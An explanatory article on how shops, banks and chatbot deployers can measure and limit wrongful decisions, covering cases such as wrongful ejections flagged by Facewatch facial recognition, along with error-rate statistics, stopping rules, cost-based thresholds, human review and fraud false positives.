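Facewatch supplies watchlists and face matching to more than 125 retail businesses in Britain. It advertises 99.98% accuracy, and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's has repeated the figure when apologising for wrongful ejections.

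IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that the 99.98% figure covers two matching algorithms and a human check by Facewatch, but not what shop staff do after the alert reaches their device. In January 2026, Sainsbury's staff ordered Warren Rajah out of a London store, though Facewatch later confirmed that he had never been in its database. In August, managers at another London store told Matt Arnold to leave while he was buying drinks. The companies blamed human error both times. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026) reports that a Sainsbury's spokesperson, discussing the January case, said the technology was not at issue and cited the 99.98% figure.

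That may describe the software accurately, but it is a poor way to count harm. The OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, treats the system's output as a necessary factor in Arnold's ejection even if human error contributed. A shop should count every wrongly confronted person once, whichever stage went wrong, before sorting the cases by cause.

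The figure also leaves out mistakes in the watchlist. If a guard with a grudge adds an innocent man, the camera will match his face correctly every time he shops. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) relays a former guard's account of this kind of malicious entry. The campaign group says it was in contact with 21 wrongly flagged people in a year. That number is a minimum, because most people in that position have never heard of Big Brother Watch.

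Facewatch's public statements also leave it unclear what the 99.98% is a percentage of, and the number of errors it implies depends on the answer. Asian Trader's *Facewatch alerts retailers to nearly 300,000 repeat offender visits in first half* (2026) reports 297,433 alerts between January and June.

- If 0.02% of alerts are wrong, Facewatch sent shops about 59 wrong alerts in those six months, or ten a month across the country.
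- If the system is wrong about 0.02% of visitors, the total depends on how many people walked in. Suppose one visitor in 2,000 sets off an alert. Then the alerts came from about 595 million visits, and the system made about 119,000 errors, some of them misses.

In *Facial recognition*, the computer scientist Dix (2026) works through the second reading with national crime figures. If shoplifting occurs on one shopping visit in 10,000, a system that flagged nobody would be 99.99% accurate, which is higher than Facewatch's 99.98%. Dix then supposes that the system errs equally often on shoplifters and on everyone else, and calculates that it would misidentify one innocent person for each shoplifter it catches. The inputs give two, since 0.02% of 10,000 visits is two errors. Dix thinks the 99.98% is most likely based on the system's training data, with perhaps equal numbers of photographs of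 shoplifters and other people. It would then be a third kind of figure, unrelated to the proportion of shoplifters among people who walk into a shop.

The per-alert reading seems the most natural for a system where a person reviews matches before they go out. If it is right, 59 wrong alerts in six months would be an impressive record. Facewatch could settle the question by publishing how many alerts it checked afterwards, who checked them, and how many were wrong. Its older figures, 99.87% for its algorithm in "live conditions" and 99.97% for staff and software combined, are ambiguous in the same way.

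Some publicity omits the possibility of error. Sims (2026), in *Retailer concerns over repeat offenders supported by Facewatch statistics*, describes the 297,433 alerts as occasions when known offenders were "positively identified". Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* more carefully calls an alert a recommendation that an image "may match". A buyer should hold the vendor to the wording of the privacy notice.

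### Testing before launch

Misses are easiest to measure before launch, because the deployer can arrange for people it knows are on the watchlist to walk in. The College of Policing describes "seeding", in which officers or staff join a test watchlist and walk past the cameras. Dividing the number of alerts by the number of passes gives the share of passes the system catches.

A supermarket could measure its miss rate in a day or two with 20 volunteers who each walk in ten times. If 170 of the 200 passes set off an alert, the miss rate is 15%. The volunteers should wear hats and glasses and arrive in the late-afternoon glare, and their watchlist photographs should be stills from the shop's own CCTV. A test with passport-quality photographs will understate the miss rate. The shop should repeat the test after changing the threshold.

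A system can complete a test without any errors and still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three: after *n* trials with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

Suppose a shop asks its chatbot 100 questions about returns and gets 100 correct answers. The bot could still be wrong 3% of the time, which would mean 60 wrong answers a day if customers ask 2,000 such questions. To show that the bot is wrong less than once in 1,000 questions, the shop needs 3,000 correct answers in a row. The questions also have to be different, because asking about the 30-day limit in 3,000 slightly different ways mostly tests one answer.

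The rule works just as well on live records. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) logs the watchlist size, faces seen, true and false alerts and outcomes for each deployment, and any shop could copy its columns. In six deployments between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, the cameras saw 116,308 faces and raised 55 alerts, none of them recorded as false. The false alert rate could therefore be as high as one in 39,000 faces, and up to 5.5% of alerts could be wrong. (Anyone who picks out a clean stretch after seeing the results will get limits that are too low. The period has to be fixed beforehand.)

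The rule also explains why an overall test is weak evidence about small groups. If a system passes 3,000 trials without an error but only 60 of them involved Black women, its error rate for Black women could be as high as 5%. This gap is serious because facial recognition cameras misidentify Black and Asian people more often than white people, and women more often than men, as the British Home Office has acknowledged.

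New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner could not rule out bias against Māori and Pacific people in the Foodstuffs trial, because the technology came from overseas and lacked local training data. Foodstuffs, citing privacy, had not collected ethnicity data on the people its staff misidentified. A Rotorua store ordered out one of them, a Māori woman, even though she had shown identification. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data ethicist, told Consumer NZ that asking shoppers about their ethnicity could offend them, but that staff could at least have noted how the person appeared. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that the Commissioner now expects the company to monitor accuracy by skin tone.

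A single shop can test misses by demographic group, because volunteers can say which groups they belong to, but it has too few false alerts to do the same for them. The trial stores averaged 21 unconfirmed alerts each in seven months, and at that rate a comparison between groups would take years. A chain can pool its stores' records, and a buyer can ask for a laboratory test. The National Physical Laboratory (2026), for example, assessed one version of Corsight's police software for accuracy and for differences between demographic groups. Such a test is only useful to a shop if it covers the version the shop will use, at a threshold close to the shop's own.

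### Errors inside a chatbot's resolution rate

Vendors often promote customer-service chatbots by their resolution rate, which usually means the share of conversations that end without a member of staff taking over. This rate is a fair measure of how much work the bot takes off the phone queue, but it is a misleading measure of quality because it counts customers as resolved even if they believe a wrong answer and leave, or give up looking for a person. The Air Canada chatbot's answer that later cost the airline $812.02 could have counted as a resolution.

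To find the errors, someone has to read transcripts. Suppose the headphone shop's dashboard shows a resolution rate of 70%. A reviewer takes 400 conversations at random, checks them against the current refund policy, and looks at the 280 that the dashboard counts as resolved:

| What really happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The customer got a correct answer or outcome | 238 |
| The bot gave a wrong answer | 14 |
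| The bot refused a valid refund | 6 |
| The customer asked for a person and never reached one | 22 |

The true resolution rate is 238 out of 400, or just under 60%. The owner should track the three kinds of error separately because they need different fixes. A wrong answer may come from an outdated policy page, a wrong refusal from the fraud score, and a failed handoff from an unstaffed queue at nine in the evening.

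Each type of error also needs its own denominator. If 40 of the 400 customers in the sample had a valid refund claim, six wrong refusals mean the bot refused 15% of them, even though those refusals are only 1.5% of the whole sample. With numbers this small, the real rate could be between about 7% and 29%, so the reviewer should read more refund conversations before anyone reports a trend. If 88 customers asked for a person, 22 failed handoffs mean that a quarter of them never reached one.

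The sample should come from all conversations, not only complaints. A customer who is told that the time limit is 30 days when it is 60 has no reason to complain if she thinks she has missed it. The reviewer should also count errors in the customer's favour, such as refunds the bot grants outside the policy. These cost the shop money, and a team that looks only for wrongful refusals may fix them by making the bot too generous.

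A fixed set of test questions with known answers is a useful addition for catching sudden failures, provided staff rerun it whenever the policy or the model changes and in every language the shop serves. The random sample covers questions that nobody thought to include.

### Measuring the benefit

Wrongful stops are easier to defend if the system prevents something worse, so a deployer has to measure the benefit as carefully as the errors. Scarlatti estimated that the Foodstuffs trial cut serious harm, such as assault, abuse and disorderly conduct, by 16%. That was about 100 incidents in the evaluator's original account and about 115 in the company's 2026 assessment. Around half of the reduction came from staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest from offenders staying away.

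Incidents that did not happen can't be observed, so the estimate depends on working out what would have happened in the 25 stores without cameras. Foodstuffs planned to compare them with a similar number of stores that had none. Sagen reports from the inquiry that the comparison stores lost enthusiasm and stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluation became a non-random study of how outcomes changed over time.

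This weakens the result but doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. If comparison stores stop reporting incidents, they look safer than they are, which makes the cameras look less effective. A before-and-after comparison can make the cameras look more effective than they are. If stores joined the trial after an unusually bad few months, incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

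Consumer NZ raised a blunter objection to the preliminary estimate of 130 avoided incidents. Foodstuffs had reported 130 cases of assault or abuse in six months across all 320 of its stores, so Consumer NZ asked how cameras in 25 of them could have prevented as many. The evaluator probably counted more kinds of incident, which would explain part of the discrepancy. A 16% cut that amounts to 115 incidents implies about 720 without the cameras, or 29 per store. Foodstuffs' own broad definition of harmful events includes breaches of trespass notices, and by that definition it recorded 7,257 across more than 300 stores in 2025, or about 12 per store every six months. The trial stores could plausibly have had two or three times that average if they were the troubled ones. But Foodstuffs refused to tell Consumer NZ how many incidents it had expected in those stores, so outsiders have to infer the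 number from other figures.

By July 2026 the evaluator's estimate for the whole period since the start of the trial had fallen to 13%. Since that period includes the trial months, the effect after the trial ended was presumably smaller still. Perhaps offenders have got used to the cameras, or perhaps the first estimate was somewhat too high by chance. Foodstuffs North Island also reports estimated falls of 23% in shoplifting and 31% in breaches of trespass. The published assessment does not say what the evaluator used for comparison after the trial.

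Even so, the cameras probably did some good. The Commissioner, who had no stake in sales of the software, found them effective but asked readers to treat the results with "a degree of caution". The number of wrongful approaches is less certain than the number of prevented incidents. Preventing about 115 incidents with nine wrongful approaches is a much better result than preventing 115 with several dozen, and the stores' notes are not enough to rule out the higher number.

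Sainsbury's *Purpose in action* reports a much larger effect, a 46% reduction in the chain's trial stores, which IBTimes UK says covers theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour. There were only two trial stores, so a couple of prolific thieves moving away could account for much of the drop. The chain planned to add about 150 stores before Christmas 2026. If it had drawn lots for the order in which stores got cameras, the stores still waiting would have served as a proper comparison at almost no cost. Any chain that cannot install everything at once can do this, as long as the waiting stores record incidents as diligently as the others.

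### Deciding in advance when to stop

The owner should write down before launch how many errors will stop the system. After a wrongful ejection, someone can always argue for waiting one more week, and people who have spent a year installing cameras will find that argument persuasive.

The trigger starts from the number of errors the deployer expects. Suppose the supermarket chain expects two wrongful stops a month, based on its tests and a pilot. (Whoever signs the assessment should see this as 24 people a year.) Some months will be worse by chance. If wrongful stops happen independently at a steady average rate *m*, the chance of exactly *k* in a month is *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!, known as the Poisson distribution. It gives the following odds for three possible triggers:

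| Stop if a month brings | Chance in a month if the rate is still 2 | Chance of at least one needless stop in a year | Chance in a month if the rate has risen to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 84% | 85% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 48% | 71% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 18% | 55% |

With a trigger of six, bad luck alone will rarely stop the cameras, but if the error rate triples, the trigger has only a 55% chance of catching the increase in the first month. A trigger of four catches it sooner but will almost certainly stop a healthy system at some point during the year. For most shops, it is sensible to stop the cameras at five or six and to hold a review within the same week if the count reaches four. A shop that can fall back on ordinary guards at little cost should lean towards a lower trigger.

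The formula assumes that errors are unrelated, and they often aren't. One poor watchlist photograph can set off hundreds of false alerts within days, as happened at Rite Aid. A quarterly review like the one at Foodstuffs would come too late to stop them. A better rule is to suspend any entry after staff reject two of its alerts, until someone looks at the photograph.

Some events should stop the system regardless of the error count. The deployer might list a search of a child, an injury, or a second wrongful stop of the same person. After Arnold was ejected from one store, Sainsbury's suspended its system there and left it running in the others. That is reasonable if the cause was local, but shop staff make the same final check in every store, so the investigation has to cover the others too.

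Triggers can fail unnoticed when nobody records the errors. In the Foodstuffs trial, the 104 unclear cases made up 6% of alerts. A deployer can count each alert without a recorded outcome as an error until someone records one, which gives store managers a strong reason to chase the missing records. It can also switch the alerts off if more than, say, 5% in any month lack a recorded outcome, and keep them off until the records are complete.

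The shop should also switch the system off if it cannot show the promised benefit by a set date, even if the system has never flagged the wrong person. If the assessment promised fewer assaults, it should specify that date and the smallest reduction that would justify scanning 7,000 people a week.

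## Putting a cost on each error and setting the threshold

A stopping rule limits how many errors the system makes, and the threshold determines which kind it makes more often. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how much worse one kind of error is than the other, even if they only accept the vendor's default.

Suppose a camera has flagged a shopper, and *p* is the probability that he really is on the watchlist. Call the cost of a wrongful action C_FP (for false positive) and the cost of a missed case C_FN (for false negative). If the guard ejects him, the expected cost, meaning the average over many such cases, is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If the guard does nothing, it is *p* × C_FN. Ejecting is the cheaper choice when

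*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

In an invented example, missing an offender costs the shop £100 in stolen goods. A manager who counts only the £100 voucher the shop sends as an apology gets a threshold of 50%. A second manager puts the innocent shopper's humiliation at £500 and gets 83%. Both then look at a bare alert that is right 69% of the time, roughly as in the Foodstuffs trial:

| Cost of a wrongful ejection | Eject above | Expected cost of ejecting | Expected cost of doing nothing |
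|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 50% | £31 | £69 |
| £500 | 83% | £155 | £69 |

The first manager ejects the person and the second doesn't, although they have the same camera and evidence. Ejection is no longer justified when a wrongful one costs more than about £223. Sainsbury's sent Matt Arnold £150 in vouchers after ejecting him, IBTimes UK reports. A shop that took £150 as the full cost of such a mistake would set its threshold at 60% and could justify ejecting people on unchecked alerts.

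The formula is a simple case of one that Elkan (2001) derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any decision with two options. The costs can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as both use the same unit. Each cost is how much more the wrong choice costs than the right one would have for the same person. If ejecting real thieves sometimes starts a fight at the door, the shop should therefore subtract the cost of those fights from the £100.

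An easy mistake is to divide one cost by the other instead of by their sum. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, does this in a worked example on loans. With costs of 1 and 5, it gives a threshold of 1/5, while Elkan's formula gives 1/6. The difference is small there, but the same mistake would give the second manager a threshold of 500%.

### A 93% match is not a 93% probability

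The formula needs a probability, but face-matching software produces a similarity score, so a figure like Foodstuffs' 93% match setting can't be used in it directly.

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains this with a weather forecaster: on the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. A shop can check its cameras in the same way by grouping past alerts by score and counting how many were right. These results are invented:

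| Match score | Alerts checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80–0.84 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 0.85–0.89 | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 0.90 and above | 60 | 54 | 90% |

The manager who needs 50% can set the cameras to 0.85, and the one who needs 83% has to set them to 0.90. The vendor's score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as alerts with higher scores are correct more often.

The table goes out of date when the base rate changes. Elkan gives a formula for the correction, which is easiest to use with odds. A 90% probability is odds of 9 to 1. If people on the list start visiting a tenth as often and nothing else changes, the odds fall to about 0.9 to 1, or 47%. The same score of 0.90 would then fail both managers' tests.

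### When to send a case to a person

So far the guard could only eject the shopper or leave him alone. A third option is to have somebody check. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the standard rule for this to a 1970 paper by Chow. Under that rule, a system should hand a case over when the expected cost of deciding it exceeds the cost of handing it over.

In the earlier example, wrongly ejecting a customer costs £500 and ignoring a correct alert costs £100. If a perfect reviewer costs £5 a case, ignoring an alert costs more on average than reviewing it when *p* is above 5%, because 5% of £100 is £5. Ejecting without a check costs more on average than reviewing when *p* is below 99%, because 1% of £500 is £5. The shop should therefore review every alert with *p* between 5% and 99%.

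Real reviewers make mistakes, and the cost of those mistakes has to be added to the £5:

£5 + *p* × (share of real matches rejected) × £100 + (1 − *p*) × (share of false matches accepted) × £500.

Three invented reviewers show how much this matters:

| Reviewer | Review between | Expected cost of reviewing a 69% alert |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 5% and 99% | £5 |
| Wrong one time in ten, in both directions | 39% and 97% | £27 |
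| Rejects 5% of real matches, accepts half of false ones | 74% and 96% | £86 |

Ignoring a 69% alert costs £69. Sending it to the third reviewer costs £86, so the shop would do better to discard the alert than to send it to that person. These figures also hold only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the camera's. Both can misidentify a shopper who looks very like someone on the list, which makes review less useful for the people who need it.

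Most shops should have a person review every alert, because few could ever justify skipping the review, even for the highest-scoring ones. By the rule of three, a shop needs about 300 alerts in a row with a given score and no errors to show that alerts with that score are right 99% of the time.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule also fails to give the best balance of errors and referrals when the probabilities are wrong. It proposes replacing the single threshold with several, tied to the possible classes.

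Reviewers can also run out of time. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes fraud teams that get more alerts than they can handle and drop the excess. A team with too many alerts should start with those closest to the 83% threshold, where deciding either way without a review costs about £83 on average and a good review saves the most.

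A deployer that can't estimate the cost of its errors can limit its referrals or its errors directly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets limits on the share of cases that go to review. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe setting a required accuracy for the cases the system decides alone, then referring as few cases as possible. Both approaches avoid the need to agree on a monetary cost for each error, but someone still has to choose the limit.

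### Milder actions need less evidence

Ejection is the harshest thing the supermarket can do with an alert, short of calling the police. A guard could also stay near the shopper, or ask him about his receipt on the way out. Each does less harm to an innocent person and prevents less theft. If an action does harm *h* when the alert is wrong and prevents a loss *g* when it is right, it beats doing nothing when *p* exceeds *h* ÷ (*h* + *g*). Again with invented figures:

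| Action | Harm if wrong | Loss prevented if right | Better than nothing above | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the shopper | £5 | £40 | 11% | From 11% to 60% |
| Ask to see a receipt | £50 | £70 | 42% | From 60% to 94% |
| Eject | £500 | £100 | 83% | Above 94% |

The last column compares all the actions with each other. Once the guard can ask for a receipt, ejection has to be better than both asking and doing nothing, which raises its threshold from 83% to 94%. A shop that offers its guards only "eject" or "ignore" will set the ejection threshold too low.

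Being watched repeatedly can still wear a person down. If the camera wrongly flags the same woman every Saturday, the £5 cost assigned to the error should rise each time. By the tenth visit, she may prefer a single unpleasant confrontation followed by an apology.

For payments, the milder action is usually to ask for proof or delay the transfer. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a three-month test in which a large international app flagged 12,474 payments as suspicious and, instead of refusing them, asked the customers to verify their payment method. Of these payments, 7,612 passed the check, and only 12 of those later led to chargebacks, in which the bank takes the money back from the merchant. Refusing those 7,612 would have stopped thousands of good payments to prevent 12 known frauds, though some victims may never have reported theirs. The check blocked the other 4,862 payments,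 but the app didn't tell the researchers how many of those customers were honest.

### Estimating the costs

The £500 for humiliation was invented, and a real shop needs a better estimate. The shop can start with the table of affected parties in its impact assessment and put a cost, or a range of costs, beside each group, including people who never dealt with the shop.

Missing an offender can lead to violence against staff as well as lost stock. IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners* cites an industry count of around 1,600 incidents of violence and abuse a day against British shop staff, up from 455 in 2019–20. Suppose one missed visit in 100 ends in an assault on a cashier, which the shop values at £5,000. That adds £50 to the cost of a miss. Suppose also that one wrongly ejected shopper in five has a child with them, and the shop values the child's distress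 at £250. That adds £50 to the cost of a wrongful ejection. The threshold becomes 550 ÷ 700, or 79%. Counting both third parties, the cashier and the child, lowers the threshold slightly.

Compensation scales are a good source for distress. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between financial firms and their customers, and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Compensation for distress or inconvenience* sets out what it typically awards:

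| Award | Typical effect of the mistake |
|---|---|
| Under £100, or an apology | A small error, quickly put right |
| £100 to £300 | Some distress or inconvenience for days or weeks |
| £300 to £750 | Considerable distress for weeks or months, or a serious short-term impact |
| £750 to £1,500 | Substantial distress, perhaps including humiliation |
| £1,500 to £5,000 | Severe disruption or effects on health |
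| Over £5,000 | The most extreme cases |

The scale is designed for financial firms, so a supermarket can use it only as a rough guide. If the shop treats a public ejection as a serious short-term impact, the cost is between £300 and £750 and the threshold is between 75% and 88%. An alert that is right 69% of the time falls below that whole range, so the shop doesn't need an exact figure. If an alert's accuracy falls within the range, the shop should use the higher threshold, to protect the person who had no say, or collect better evidence.

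The Ombudsman also refuses to value a customer's lost time by their hourly wage, because everyone's time is "equally precious". A shop should do the same, or it will assign a lower cost to wrongly ejecting a cleaner than a lawyer. The same mistake can still harm two people differently. In one of the Ombudsman's examples, a neighbour picks up a misdirected bank statement and leaves it sealed. In another, a relative opens one, which starts a family row.

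The compensation a company has paid is a much worse guide. UK financial firms paid an average of £215 per upheld complaint in the second half of 2025, according to Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m*. If one wronged customer in ten complains and the firm upholds half of those complaints, it pays about £11 per wronged customer. That figure is the cost to the firm, and it would fall further if the complaints page were harder to find, because fewer customers would complain.

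Court awards mostly reflect what a claimant could prove. Moffatt's award against Air Canada, for instance, included nothing for the months of emails. Surveys can reach people who never complained, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. People usually name a larger sum when asked what they would accept for a humiliation than when asked what they would pay to avoid it. It is better to ask people the system has flagged whether they came back, how long the problem took to sort out, and who was with them.

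Deployers should also avoid counting a loss twice. A £100 voucher moves part of the shopper's loss to the shop, so it should be counted as part of the £500.

### What false fraud blocks and account closures cost

Banks have counted these errors for longer than shops have, and their sums show what happens when only the firm's own losses go in.

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, tested a new fraud model on card payments from the Spanish bank BBVA. The test set contained 1.85 million payments, all on cards that had been used fraudulently, and the bank's existing system wrongly flagged 289,124 legitimate ones. The researchers estimated that these errors cost the bank €319,422, or about €1.10 each. They assumed that half the sales would go through on a second try, and counted as a loss only the 1.75% fee the bank would have earned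 on the rest. These figures imply that the wrongly flagged payments were worth about €36.5 million.

The system missed 4,741 frauds, which cost €125,138, or about €26 each. Using those averages in the formula, the bank should block any payment with more than a 4% chance of being fraudulent. Adding €10 to the cost of wrongly blocking a payment, for the customer's trouble, raises the threshold to 30%.

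The low price also affected the new model. When Wedge and colleagues weighted its scores by the size of each payment, the total cost fell by about €423,000, but the number of wrongly flagged payments rose from 53,592 to 133,254. The bank saved roughly €5.30 for each additional payment it wrongly flagged. If a wrongly flagged payment costs the customer and the shop together more than that, the change did more harm than good. The final model still raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the bank's existing system. The researchers noted that the effect on customer retention had yet to be measured.

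*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* goes further and treats a wrongly declined payment as causing no direct loss. With C_FP at zero, the formula would block every payment, so the method needs a second measure to penalise excessive alerts.

Elkan's example sets the cost of annoying an honest customer by refusing a payment at $20. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, approving one loses its full value, and approving an honest one earns 2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. This is sensible if a wrongful refusal always does $20 of harm. But a customer whose $1,000 payment was the deposit on a flat may lose the flat, and the bank will refuse her payment at a lower chance of fraud than a small one unless the cost assigned to a wrongful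 refusal also rises with the amount.

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) estimates the business lost through a wrongful block by multiplying the share of customers who leave soon afterwards by what each is worth to the bank. If 2% leave and each is worth £400, a wrongful block costs £8 on average. The bank should first subtract customers who would have left anyway. This method assigns no cost to blocking customers who can't leave because no other bank will take them, although they probably suffer most.

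The evidence on how many leave comes largely from companies that sell payment services:

- American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* reports older research by the payments firm Fiserv, in which the number of active cards dropped 20% after two or more wrongful refusals, and monthly spending dropped 15%.
- Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) says that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines. People who get four declines may differ from others in many ways, so the declines need not have caused all of that.
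- Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives* found that 26% of declined cardholders shopped less with the merchant and 32% stopped altogether. It surveyed 3,200 Americans, and Riskified, a fraud-prevention vendor, sponsored the paper.

Javelin's paper is also the source of the much-repeated $118 billion a year. That was the value of the payments declined, which is more than merchants lost, because many customers pay with another card. *Understanding the True Cost of False Declines*, a page by the vendor ClearSale, calls the $118 billion lost revenue and adds a projection of $443 billion by 2021. PNC's *Payment optimization in the digital era* presents the $443 billion as the current annual cost of false declines. A bank should use its own records of which customers stopped using their card instead of these totals.

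Missed fraud also drives customers away, so C_FN is larger than the sum stolen. Vamsi Kanuri studied 422,953 customers of a large US bank over five years and found that victims lose trust and close their accounts if the bank can't tell them who was responsible, according to the Mendoza College of Business.

Closing an account does more damage than blocking a payment, and the public figures don't show how often it is a mistake. UK firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). That is 11% more than the year before and ten times as many as in 2016/17. Many of those customers were presumably criminals, but if even 1% were innocent, that would be about 4,500 people or businesses in a year.

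Few customers complain when a bank closes their account. Today in the Markets carries a newspaper report that the Ombudsman received almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in the year to April 2024, and that 36% of rulings favoured the customer. Banks ended 408,218 customer relationships over financial crime in about the same period, so even if every complaint concerned one of these, fewer than 1 in 100 of those customers complained.

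Customers who do complain may get nothing for the block itself. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5827348*, the Co-operative Bank's automated system stopped a customer's £1,600 payment in January 2025. The bank then froze his account for 20 days and decided to close it. The Ombudsman found the block, the review and the closure fair, and approved the £125 the bank had offered for wrong information, missed callbacks and a long wait on the phone. That is a reasonable way to judge fault, but a bank that used such decisions to estimate the cost of false positives would enter zero for any block that followed the rules, however much it harmed the customer.

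### When should a chatbot hand over?

A chatbot can answer a question itself or pass it to staff. If a wrong answer costs W and a handoff costs H, and staff get the answer right, the bot should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − H ÷ W. This is Chow's rule with a single kind of error.

Suppose the headphones cost £80, and half the customers who are wrongly refused a refund give up. A wrong answer then costs £40 on average. If a handoff costs £4 in staff time, the bot should answer refund questions only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. For a question about opening hours, where a mistake costs perhaps £5, the threshold is 20%. A single threshold for every topic will be too low for refunds or too high for opening hours.

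A needless handoff also makes the customer wait. If avoiding that wait is worth £2 to her, H rises to £6 and the refund threshold falls to 85%. At nine in the evening, when nobody is on duty, she would have to wait until morning. The bot should then say that it isn't sure and take her details, because a longer wait for staff doesn't make its guess any more accurate.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes the same arithmetic for testing language models. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. It would gain one point for a correct answer, gain none for "I don't know", and lose *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. When *t* is 90%, it loses nine points for a mistake. The refund bot has the same nine-to-one ratio, since a correct answer saves a £4 handoff and a wrong one costs £36 more than a handoff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper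 gave no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. A shop also rewards guessing when it pays its vendor by resolution rate.

The bot's confidence needs the same check as the camera's score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. If reviewers find that refund answers the bot gives with 95% confidence are correct only 80% of the time, those answers should go to staff.

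### Harms that should not be for sale

Many people will object to putting a price on these errors at all. If only the total in pounds matters, preventing enough thefts of razor blades can justify a false accusation, even though the person accused gets none of the savings. Worse, the same formula would justify discrimination, such as stopping every teenager of one race, if a shop could show that this saved money. Pricing humiliation may also teach staff to treat it as a business expense.

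It is best to set hard limits first and minimise cost only within them. The law already does this in places. In the Co-operative case, the Ombudsman accepted that banks may decide how much risk to accept, but said they shouldn't refuse someone an account out of unfair bias or unlawful discrimination. That limit applies however much fraud a refusal might prevent. The supermarket could add other limits: no alert based on race or disability, no search of a child, no ejection before a person has compared the photographs, and no more than a fixed number of wrongful stops a month.

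Wedge and colleagues required their model to catch at least 89% of fraud, then looked for the threshold with the fewest false alarms. A shop can instead set a maximum number of innocent people it is prepared to stop, then choose the threshold that catches the most offenders within that limit.

This answers the objection better for some harms than for others. A shop can always keep a rule against searching children, but it can't promise never to accuse an innocent person unless it stops accusing people. Any limit above zero is therefore still a trade-off and implies a price. If cutting wrongful ejections from four a month to two means missing 30 more offenders at £100 each, a shop that refuses the change values avoiding a wrongful ejection at less than £1,500. Whoever signs the assessment ought to see that figure, even though working it out is uncomfortable.

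A limit on the total can also hide an unfair split. Suppose that, at one threshold, 160 alerts about men are right 90% of the time and 40 alerts about women are right 65% of the time. Together they are right 85% of the time, which passes the 83% test. But women are the subject of only a fifth of the alerts and 14 of the 30 false ones, and ejecting a woman because of an alert does more harm on average than it prevents.

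Using a separate threshold for each group might even out the errors, but the shop would first have to guess every shopper's sex or race from camera images, and treating people differently on that basis may be unlawful. It is safer to raise the shared threshold until alerts about the worst-served group pass the test, although the shop will then miss more offenders in the other groups. Branches may also need different thresholds. In a town with one supermarket, a wrongly ejected shopper without a car may have nowhere else to buy food that day, so the branch there needs stronger evidence than one with three competitors on the same street.

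## Checking an alert before anyone acts on it

Some alerts will lead staff to the wrong person, however carefully a shop sets its threshold. The last chance to notice the mistake is in the minute or two between the guard receiving the alert and speaking to the shopper. Companies that use face matching usually say that a trained person checks every alert at this point, but that check can achieve very little. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of human control.

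### How British shops ejected the wrong people

Before a guard tells someone to leave, somebody has to put the right person on the watchlist, the software has to match the right face, and staff have to find that person among the shoppers. In the recent British cases involving Facewatch, the mistakes the companies have admitted were made in compiling the watchlist or in finding the person in the shop.

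Ian Clayton, who is 67, had to leave a Home Bargains shop in Chester after the cameras flagged him. *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Facewatch at first sent him a photograph and accused him of hiding goods in a bag. After a review, the company told him that he should never have been on its system and deleted his details. *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026) reports that staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long in April 2025 that he had stolen £75 worth of goods twenty days earlier, but CCTV showed him paying £7 for cat treats. Facewatch suspended the user who had submitted the report.

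Someone needed to check the accusation itself, ideally by watching the original footage before the entry took effect. Comparing photographs at the door would probably not have helped either man, because the picture on the list was of him.

On 27 January 2026, staff at the Sainsbury's store in Elephant and Castle told Warren Rajah to leave and took away his shopping. They had confused him with an offender on the facial recognition watchlist who was in the store at the same time, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a 'criminal' after facial recognition error*. Rajah was never on the watchlist and had not set off an alert.

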